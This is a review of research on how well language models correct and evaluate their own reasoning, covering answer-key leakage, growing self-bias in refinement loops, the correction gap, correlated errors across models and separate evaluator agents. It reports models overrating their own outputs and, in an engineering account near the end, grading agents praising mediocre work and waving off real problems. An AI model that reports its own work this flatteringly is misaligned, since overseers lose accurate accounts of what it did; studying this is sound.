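Researchers had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to the use of the answer key. In those experiments, the program stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the key, so the model never revised a right answer and accuracy could not fall.

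Huang and colleagues ran a self-correction loop with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The test data included CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds with the key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
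| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Access to the answer key can account for most of a gain from self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it had not yet tried, two rounds with the key would have corrected half of its wrong answers and raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. Its actual accuracy after self-correction with the key was 89.7%.

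No model improved on any benchmark without the answer key. The size of the losses is less certain for the stronger models, because Huang and colleagues tested them on only 200 questions per benchmark. GPT-4's drop from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions. With the best of three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. The losses for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and for Llama-2 are far too large to be chance.

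GPT-3.5 must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA. The prompt told it to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In the mathematics test by Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT, a model from the same line, approved nearly every answer. These opposite failures, on different tasks and with different prompts, suggest that the models had little ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and that the wording mostly changed how readily they accepted an answer.

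Huang and colleagues also found that one of the gains in *Self-Refine* came from an unclear first prompt. In the task with 20 to 30 given words, the first prompt didn't clearly require the model to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which were missing. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, the original prompts scored 53.0 before refinement and 61.1 after it. When the first prompt clearly required all the words, the first draft scored 81.8, and refinement lowered that to 75.1.

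A fair test also has to account for the number of requests, since one round of self-correction takes three. A majority vote over three sampled answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%. In a related method, three copies of the model debated their answers for two rounds, using nine responses in total. The debate scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

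*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) still uses the stricter protocol. It tests Self-Refine with generic feedback prompts, because prompts with task-specific advice can inflate Self-Refine's results.

### How the model's scores drift from the truth

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured what happens to the evaluator over ten rounds of refinement. Their loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version it would replace. For each text i, let ŝᵢ be the model's score and sᵢ an external score on the same scale. The bias is the average gap:

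Bias = (1/n) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)

A positive bias means the model overrates its own work on average. The average can hide an uneven pattern, for example when a few large overestimates cancel many small underestimates. Xu and colleagues therefore also used distance skewness, which is 0 if the gaps are symmetric around zero and 1 if they are all equal and nonzero. Gaps of +2 and −2 give 0, gaps of +2 and +2 give 1, and gaps of +4 and 0 give 0.5.

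They tested six models on three tasks.

- **Translation into English** from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. The model listed the errors in each translation, and the program subtracted 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, down to −25. The external score came from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation. Xu and colleagues rescaled its scores to match the distribution of human ratings.
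- **Writing with about 30 given words**, with 100 sets of words. A text scored 1 if it used every word and 0 otherwise.
- **Mathematics**, with 100 problems from the MATH benchmark. A solution scored 1 if its answer matched the key and 0 otherwise.

In translation, all six models overrated their own work, and this bias grew over the rounds of self-refinement. GPT-4 and Gemini were less biased than GPT-3.5 and the open models. The BLEURT scores of GPT-4's and Gemini's translations did not improve, although both models rated their translations higher and higher. Bias also grew in mathematics for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, the three models that Xu and colleagues plotted.

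The rescaling makes the absolute size of the translation bias uncertain, so the human ratings are a useful check. One graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations per model before refinement and after ten rounds, and the ratings showed no measurable improvement in quality.

| Model | Bias before refinement | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
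| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

GPT-3.5 had little room to get worse, because the bias can't exceed 25.

In one Yoruba example, the reference translation describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Over two refinements, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but the translation still described four rats developing diabetes. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0, a perfect score.

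On the word-coverage task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that used every word rose from about 2% initially to about 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off. Its bias was low while its texts were missing many words, because those omissions were easy to spot, and rose sharply as coverage improved. GPT-4 started at about 40% coverage and had a higher bias from the start because it had trouble finding the few words still missing. The loop removes the errors that the evaluator can detect, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones it misses.

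### Why keeping the higher score selects for errors

The acceptance rule makes the bias grow even if the evaluator is right on average. Suppose every version of a text has the same true quality, and each of the model's scores is independently 3 points too high or 3 points too low with equal chance. The average bias of the first draft is then 0. The program replaces the draft only if the revision scores higher, which happens here only when the model underrated the draft and overrated the revision. After one round, the kept version has an error of −3 only if both scores were too low, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average bias is 1.5. After n rounds, it is 3 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ), or about 2.6 after three, although the text is no better.

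The rule can also make the text worse. If the revision is really 1 point worse than the draft, the program still keeps it when the model scores the draft 3 points too low and the revision 3 points too high, which happens a quarter of the time.

When a model rewords a text until its own score for the text rises, scoring errors can inflate the final score. Scoring the final version again would remove this inflation if the errors were random, but not if the model always overrates certain texts, such as fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Repeated rewording can lead the model to such texts.

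Selection also increases bias, even without revision. When Xu and colleagues had a model sample several Yoruba translations and keep the one it scored highest, LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 with one sample to 20.9 with 32. DeepSeekMoE's rose from 14.8 to 18.5, and Mixtral's rose from 12.4 to 18.5 after a dip at four samples. Some methods train a model on its own top-scored samples, which could pass the bias on to its next version.

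Xu and colleagues call the gap "self-bias" and define it as a model's tendency to favour its own output. The statistic can't separate this tendency from general leniency, but one of their experiments comes closer to doing so. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini scored translations by a separate system, and GPT-4 and Gemini underrated them. Each model then rewrote the translations in its own words. The rewriting lowered the quality, but the models judged the results to be better, so their bias rose. This fits a preference for familiar style, though the models could also have been rewarding fluent text from any author. In the refinement experiments, fluency and understandability did improve over the rounds, as measured by a separate program.

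### What reduced the bias

External feedback was the most effective change. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with the reference and marks the place, type and severity of each error, but doesn't supply the correction. With this feedback, the quality of all three models' Yoruba translations rose steadily over five rounds, and their bias was much lower. GPT-4's translation about the mice improved from −11 to −2 and then −1 on the human scale. Because InstructScore needs a reference translation, the experiment is closer to Huang and colleagues' runs with the answer key than to translating a new sentence, for which a user would have no reference. But it shows that the models could fix errors that were pointed out to them.

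Using a larger model also limited the growth of bias. Xu and colleagues compared LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on a single language pair. The largest model's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the other two kept growing.

### The same error in the user's message and in the model's own

A model that overlooks a mistake may be unable to detect it, or may be able to detect it but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguished these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, the wrong answer is placed in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui then checked whether the model reached the right answer.

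The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 PRM800K solutions with mistakes made by language models. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models without reasoning training. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, then "Wait" |
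|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Inserted into GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real errors from PRM800K | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui reports an average "Self-Correction Blind Spot" of 64.5%. This is the relative drop in accuracy when errors are in the model's reply instead of the user's message, or 1 − (reply accuracy / message accuracy). Later work, including Brilliant's preprint, mistakenly describes it as a failure rate. On GSM8K, the models failed to correct errors in their own reply about 82% of the time and errors in the user's message about 12% of the time. Tsui's measure also differs from an evaluator's blind spot, so "correction gap" is a clearer name.

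Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the question and the error are identical in both conditions. A model that corrects the error in the user's message has the information it needs to correct it in its own reply. The gap also appeared in closed models (52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4) and in tests of logical deduction and object tracking.

That argument covers only the errors a model corrects in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of the PRM800K errors there and 2.0% in its own reply. Its gap is 89%, but it missed most of the errors in both positions. Tsui also collected natural mistakes by three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and moved them into the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They may have been unable to fix the remaining 90% or so in either position.

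The conditions also differ in more than who seems to have made the error. The model has to reply to a wrong answer in the user's message, but when the wrong answer ends its own reply, it can stop there, and nobody has asked it to check. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the role from the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to the role. Neither condition is quite a refinement loop, in which the program prompts the model to check. Tree of Thoughts puts each candidate in a new prompt, which is closer to the user-message condition, where the models did well. The 64.5% is therefore weak evidence of how often an evaluator in a tree search will miss an error.

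Brilliant argues from such results that an evaluator should judge candidates in a fresh context, without the reasoning that produced them, and that the same model can be the evaluator. The advice is sensible, but the preprint reports no measurements. In the VeriMap audit, vision models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers even in a fresh context.

### Removing the gap with a word, or with training

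Adding "Wait" reduced the correction gap by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every question in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so it doesn't measure how often the same word would make a model abandon a right answer. Huang and colleagues found that models often did this when a prompt pushed them to doubt themselves.

Tsui attributes the gap to the examples that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, which rarely show an answer being corrected partway through. In five widely used collections, the typical example contains no word that marks a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words per example.

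To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, nearly all of them on subjects other than mathematics. The gap fell by 76.0%. On the GSM8K errors, the model's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply, and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. The drop in accuracy on user errors accounts for a small part of the narrowing.

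Tsui also compared the activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same error in each condition. The average difference gave a direction that seems to represent whose turn the error is in. Shifting Llama's activations in this direction, towards the state for a user's message, raised its accuracy on the GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works differently.

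### A proposed cause, and its weak points

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation of the gap. Each token a model writes changes its hidden state, the numbers that represent the text so far. The paper treats an error as a small disturbance to that state and describes how it spreads by multiplying one matrix per step. Whether the disturbance grows or fades under repeated application depends on the product's spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the correction gap appears exactly when ρ is at least 1. In their account, the model's own error then grows until the model's predictions treat it as normal, while a user's error arrives as text and remains detectable.

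The explanation is circular because it relies on the difference it should explain. In Tsui's benchmark, the model receives both errors as text, and neither starts as a disturbance in its hidden state.

Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of why "Wait" works also has problems. They claim that a correcting word works if its strength, between 0 and 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But the gap exists only when ρ is at least 1, which makes this threshold zero or negative, so practically any word should work. They explain the success of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no gap. Their proof also arrives at the opposite inequality, that the strength must be below the threshold.

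Petrova and Vejsiu's theory is best treated as a conjecture, because the reported experiments don't settle whether it is correct. The reported average gap over four text models is 64.5%, but the individual rates are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%.

### Checks inside the traces of reasoning models

Reasoning models showed little or no correction gap in Tsui's tests, and some corrected errors in their own reply slightly more often than errors in the user's message. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long trace, reached the right answer after 56.7% of the errors planted in its reply, compared with 90.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Adding "Wait" to DeepSeek-V3's reply raised its rate to 90.2%, so the model already had much of the ability to correct itself.

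Qwen3-32B shows the same thing with a single set of weights. It recovered from 4.5% of the planted errors with its reasoning mode off and from 89.4% with it on. A model whose training included plenty of self-correction can still fail to use it in one mode.

Reinforcement learning probably contributed to this change. It rewards a reasoning model for the final answer, so a trace that goes wrong and recovers can receive as much reward as one without errors. A model can also learn by imitation to recover from errors. DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama were trained on 600,000 reasoning traces, and their correction gap was 84.1% smaller on average than that of the original models. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter version still had a gap of 49% on the trivial questions.

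These results show how well a model recovers from errors that someone else planted. They probably overstate how often a check inside the trace overturns the model's own wrong first answer, because many planted errors are on questions the model could have answered, whereas its own errors come from questions it finds hard. A direct measurement would compare the first complete answer in each trace with the final one and count both the wrong answers the model corrects and the right answers it abandons.

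### Which older results still hold

Huang and colleagues' rules for a fair test apply to any model. An experiment that stops revising once the answer is correct, leaves instructions out of the first prompt or ignores the extra requests will overstate a new model's ability to correct itself, as it did with GPT-3.5. The accuracy figures in their paper and in *Self-Refine* are for models that developers have since replaced.

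Their broader claim, that models can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback, no longer holds for errors within a trace, at least planted ones. It still fairly describes some loops that prompt the model for a separate review. In 2026, for example, the five-round loop on medical images lowered the accuracy of small vision models.

Other models of about the same age should do better. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test, Gemma 3 27B rejected 2% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a loop that revised only the rejected answers would lose 1.5 points of accuracy if every revision of a right answer made it wrong. It would still gain accuracy overall if the model corrected more than about one in five of the wrong answers it rejected. On questions of pure recall, the model may not manage that without a source to consult.

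Xu and colleagues' explanation of how the bias grows applies to any evaluator that makes mistakes, because the bias comes from keeping whichever version scores higher. Their 2024 figures don't establish how large the effect is in current models. A developer can check for it by scoring a sample of first drafts and final versions against an outside standard. If the model's own scores have risen much more than the outside ones, the extra rounds are mostly selecting for its scoring mistakes.

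## Using a different or specially trained evaluator

External feedback reduced the bias in Xu and colleagues' refinement loops, but it came from a program that had the reference translation. Without a reference, a developer can change the evaluator by using another model, training the same model to judge, or changing the input it judges from. Each change helps only to the extent that the new evaluator catches errors the old one missed.

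### How often different models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap on three datasets. Two contain models' answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions from public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

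For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. This removes the agreement that two strong models show because both are usually right. Helm questions have three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. They would agree less often on most of the Hugging Face questions, which have ten options.

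| Leaderboard | Agreement expected from random choice | Average agreement found | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33% | 60% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% | 100% |

Models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for these shared features. On Helm, their regression implies that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both miss if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and to about 52% if each is one standard deviation less accurate. In the résumé ratings, more accurate models also deviated from the human ratings in more similar ways.

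Random choice is a weak baseline, because a tempting wrong option can attract models that have nothing else in common. A faulty answer key can also make models appear to share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 difficult questions, and found 160 that every model missed. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%.

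On one question, all 37 models gave the same answer that was marked wrong, and on each of six others, 36 of them did. Six of these seven questions were flawed, because the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley regards such cases as exceptional and the key as usually correct, but they show that an answer shared by nearly all models can be right even when it is marked wrong.

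Every pair of models in Bradley's data shared wrong answers more often than chance, but the size of the effect is less certain. The median pair was 13 standard deviations above chance, which is only about 6 percentage points given about 4,600 shared errors per pair. Kim and colleagues found an excess of 30 points on the Hugging Face questions, which appear to come from the same test. The two studies covered different models, but agreement in Kim's regression is near 40% even for pairs with no company or architecture in common, so the difference remains unexplained.

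### Predicting which models fail together

A developer choosing an evaluator could use a way to tell in advance which models fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether a model's ordinary writing provides one. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the answers using a file-compression program. The distance between two texts x and y is

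NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the length of a text after compression and xy is the two texts joined together. If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the joined text to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. The more patterns the texts share, the shorter the joined file and the smaller the distance. The distance also depends on which characters a model uses, so the researchers scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled texts did not predict.

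They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks. Their baseline accounted for how often the other models chose each wrong answer, which is a better standard than random choice. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers above the baseline fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the most different.

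A correlation of −0.22 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The result also depends on the scrambling step, because the raw distance had a weak association in the opposite direction. Tieman and Markou did not test whether an evaluator chosen this way catches more errors.

### From shared answers to shared verdicts

These three studies compare answers, whereas an evaluator gives a verdict on a candidate. Answers and verdicts are closely linked if the evaluator solves the problem itself and accepts candidates that match its solution, as Zhou and colleagues found evaluators often do. Its false acceptance rate is then the share of the generator's errors on which it also fails, multiplied by how often the two models agree when both are wrong. If the evaluator fails on half of the questions the generator missed, and the models agree on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the wrong answers. A second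 model can therefore catch most of the generator's errors even when the two models' mistakes are strongly correlated. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model repeated few of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors.

Kim and colleagues used models' own answers as the answer key for judging other models. On Helm, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it counted wrong answers that matched its own as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. An evaluator of this kind will therefore reject some of the best candidates from a generator stronger than itself.

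Lu and colleagues measured how much an evaluator helps by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. They tested 144 pairings of 12 models, drawing up to ten answers until the evaluator accepted one, and found that verifier gain predicted the improvement well. On average, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from their own family, and largest when they checked answers from other families.

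Some of this advantage may come from how accurate the generators were. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 50% to 75% for a generator that is right half the time, but only from 90% to 96% for one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model checking other families often checks weaker generators, which have more room to improve. Lu and colleagues' averages are better evidence that strong models are useful evaluators of other models than that a strong model is best evaluated by an outside one.

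Adding more outside models brings diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on language inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The nine votes together provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent votes, and no way of weighting them could extract more. People also disagree about some of these items, so ambiguity may explain part of the overlap among the judges.

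Retraining a judge with a new random seed reduces error correlation less than switching to a different model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

### Independence and competence

An evaluator that makes different mistakes from the generator can still be too weak to help. In the earlier example, a model is right 60% of the time. As an evaluator, it accepts every right answer and 60% of its wrong ones, including all those in its blind spot. Suppose the developer adds a second check and keeps only the answers that pass both. The evaluators in the table are invented.

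| Second evaluator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right, second check alone | Same, after both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 100% | 60% | 71% | 74% |
| A better model that misses only errors the first one also misses | 95% | 40% | 78% | 78% |
| A weaker model with independent errors | 80% | 40% | 75% | 83% |
| A much weaker model with independent errors | 70% | 60% | 64% | 74% |

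The better model works best as the only check. The weaker, independent model adds more to an existing check, but it also rejects a fifth of the right answers. The much weaker model adds no more than asking the first model again. The last two rows assume independence, which is optimistic because a weak evaluator usually fails on the same hard questions as other evaluators.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how competence matters in a cascade, where a cheap model answers every question and an evaluator decides which answers to replace with a stronger model's. Their generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their evaluators were OpenAI models that saw the question and solution but not the reference answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter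 model's. The rates for the three largest generators were within the margin of error of one another.

The evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, stayed the same throughout and came from a different developer than the generators. Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler errors, which a fixed evaluator misses whether or not it shares the generator's biases. The larger models' remaining errors may also fall on harder questions, which GPT-4o-mini is more likely to get wrong. Under either explanation, a fixed evaluator would become less reliable as the generator improves.

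On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the researchers kept the same 7-billion-parameter generator and changed the evaluator. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted 5% to 9%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected about 15% of the right ones. About 96% of the answers it accepted were right. Even if GPT-4o-mini had accepted every right answer, that share would have been at most 79%.

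Rajput and colleagues argue that the stronger evaluator cancels the cascade's savings by sending nearly half of the questions to the expensive model. But a perfect evaluator would have sent 39%, so excess caution added only about 7 percentage points. A strict evaluator is a better tradeoff in a search, where wrongly rejecting a right answer often only means drawing another sample.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that an evaluator may not need to be as strong as a leading generator, because the models they tested judged steps of their own proofs more reliably than they wrote them. But the weakest generator in their test, Claude Sonnet 4, also judged the stronger models' proofs poorly, and in Jain's small AIME test an outside evaluator helped only when it was stronger than the generator.

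### Training a model to check itself

Developers can also keep the same model and train it to judge. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Yuxin Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each training step, the model wrote eight answers to each of a batch of mathematics questions, and a program labelled each answer right or wrong by checking it against a reference. The model then saw a question with one of its answers and judged whether the answer was right. It earned a reward when its verdict matched the label, but none for solving problems. Half of the answers in each batch were wrong, so the model could not do well by accepting every answer.

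The new information comes from the reference answers. If the model had supplied the labels itself, it would have marked every error it couldn't detect as correct, and training would have reinforced those errors.

Rajput and colleagues simulated a related problem with a simple classifier whose evaluator had a fixed blind spot. Training only on corrected versions of the rejected answers reduced the error rate of the delivered answers from 33% to 25%. Training on the accepted answers as well reduced it only to 30%. When they trained a real Qwen model the first way, its answers got worse. The evaluator's estimate of the cascade's error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%.

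Yuxin Chen and colleagues tested whether the skill transfers by having their models judge solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the share of correct verdicts, with models trained to solve problems for comparison.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
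| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped at every size, but the gain shrank from 17 points to 5 as model size increased. Training to solve helped the largest model almost as much. The other model is also a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so this tests transfer to a related model.

The trained models also got better at noticing mistakes while solving problems. In a test on 1,545 problems, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into partial solutions, and models trained to judge recovered more often than models trained to solve. Both kinds of model were about equally accurate on ordinary problems, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens.

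The benefit for choosing among samples was modest. Before training, adding the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts to a majority vote changed the vote's accuracy by −3.6 to +0.2 points on four benchmarks. After training, the change was 0 to +3.4 points. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, was one problem out of 30.

Training may also have left out the hardest errors. The researchers discarded every question on which all eight sampled answers were wrong, because such questions were usually too hard for the model. Many self-consistent errors occur on those questions, so the model had little practice at rejecting them. The accuracy figures also combine false acceptances with false rejections, so they show that the models became better evaluators, but not that their errors became less correlated with the generator's.

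Yuxin Chen and colleagues tested only small models, and only on mathematics. Similar gains seem less likely on factual recall, because a model that learns to check arguments may be able to apply that skill to new problems, while a model trained on a labeled factual question mostly learns that one fact.

### What a fresh context changes

The easiest change is to have the same model judge in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a procedure for reviewing code, documents and scripts this way. A program gives the finished work to the model in a new session, without the original conversation, and asks it to check facts, consistency, fitness for use, possible misreadings and omissions. The reviewer no longer sees the reasoning that led to a mistake, but it has the same weights, so a false belief or a weak skill remains.

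*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reanalysed the original experiment and added other models as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each, 150 in total. The table shows the reviewers' F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors.

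| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, shown the original request | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown the original request | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shown the original request | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | 21.7% |

The 1.5-point gain from a new session was not statistically significant. In the table, only the repeated review differed significantly from the new-session review, and it did worse. Two reviews by Claude in separate new sessions shared 52% of their detected errors, and a new-session review shared 60% with a same-session one. Claude's overlap was 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the session therefore had little effect on which errors were found, less than changing the model did.

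A pair of new-session reviews, one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so much of the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors compared with 82 on the 29 pieces that Song could compare. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had found errors independently, they would together have found about 96.

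These results call for caution. Song is the only author, the work hasn't been peer reviewed, and the raw output from the Claude reviews wasn't saved, so nobody can check those reviews. The program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but many of Claude's new-session reviews were in English, which may have lowered their scores. Planted errors also differ from mistakes caused by gaps in a model's own knowledge.

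Other evidence suggests that a new session can fix failures like those behind Tsui's correction gap, where a model has the knowledge to correct its own reply but doesn't use it. In the VeriMap audit, however, vision models accepted most of their own wrong answers even in a fresh context, and they remained poor evaluators with MirageCheck.

### Separate agents in practice

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in a March 2026 engineering post that Claude agents tended to praise their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. One of the company's engineers therefore built a system in which one agent wrote an application and a separate agent graded it. The evaluator clicked through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and compared it with written criteria. If the work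 fell below the threshold on any criterion, it went back to the first agent with detailed feedback.

Separating the evaluator from the generator did not remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt, and the grading became reasonable only after several rounds of this. The engineer's main finding is that making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

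When the engineer asked for a program for making video games, a single agent produced one whose games did not respond to the controls. The full system produced one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison can't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the full system also had a planning agent, and the engineer built each version once and judged the results personally. The evaluator also ran the program, which gave it information that rereading the code would not. The evaluator was less useful on a music application, since Claude could not hear the output.

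The evaluator became less useful as the generator improved. With Claude Opus 4.5, it caught problems throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, the generator could handle many of those tasks alone, and checking them only added overhead. On harder parts, the evaluator still found gaps, such as a recording button that captured no sound.

If an evaluator's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its rejections are mistakes when the generator is more accurate. Suppose an evaluator rejects 5% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time, the evaluator rejects 28 wrong answers and 3 right ones in every 100. If the generator is right 98% of the time, the evaluator rejects about 1 wrong answer and 5 right ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

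### When each change pays

Having the model review its work in a new session is a reasonable default because it needs no second model or training data. It helps when the model could find the mistake but is misled by its earlier reasoning or hasn't been asked to check. If a model gives the same wrong answer to the question in several new sessions, another review in a new session is unlikely to help.

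A second model is useful as an evaluator when it can do the task well enough to tell right answers from wrong ones and fails on different questions from the generator. Whether the two models come from different companies is only a rough guide to this. A developer can collect answers from the generator, mark them against a reference, and compare how often each possible evaluator accepts the right and the wrong ones. Telling a 60% false acceptance rate from a 40% rate takes roughly 100 wrong answers per evaluator if they judge separate sets, and fewer if they judge the same set and tend to make the same mistakes. If the generator is right 80% of the time, the developer has to mark about 500 answers to find 100 wrong ones. The developer needs to repeat the test after upgrading the generator, because a stronger generator's errors may be harder to catch.

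Training an evaluator is worthwhile when reference answers are available during development but not after deployment, and when its checking skill carries over to new questions. The training data should include questions that the model consistently gets wrong, if it can learn to recognise those errors. If a program can check answers after deployment, running it is usually better than using a trained judge. CodeLlama became a much better evaluator when given the results of its SQL queries, without any extra training.

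When every available model makes the same factual error, detecting it requires evidence from outside the models, such as a document, a measurement or an answer from a person who knows. A new session or a larger panel of models will not expose it.
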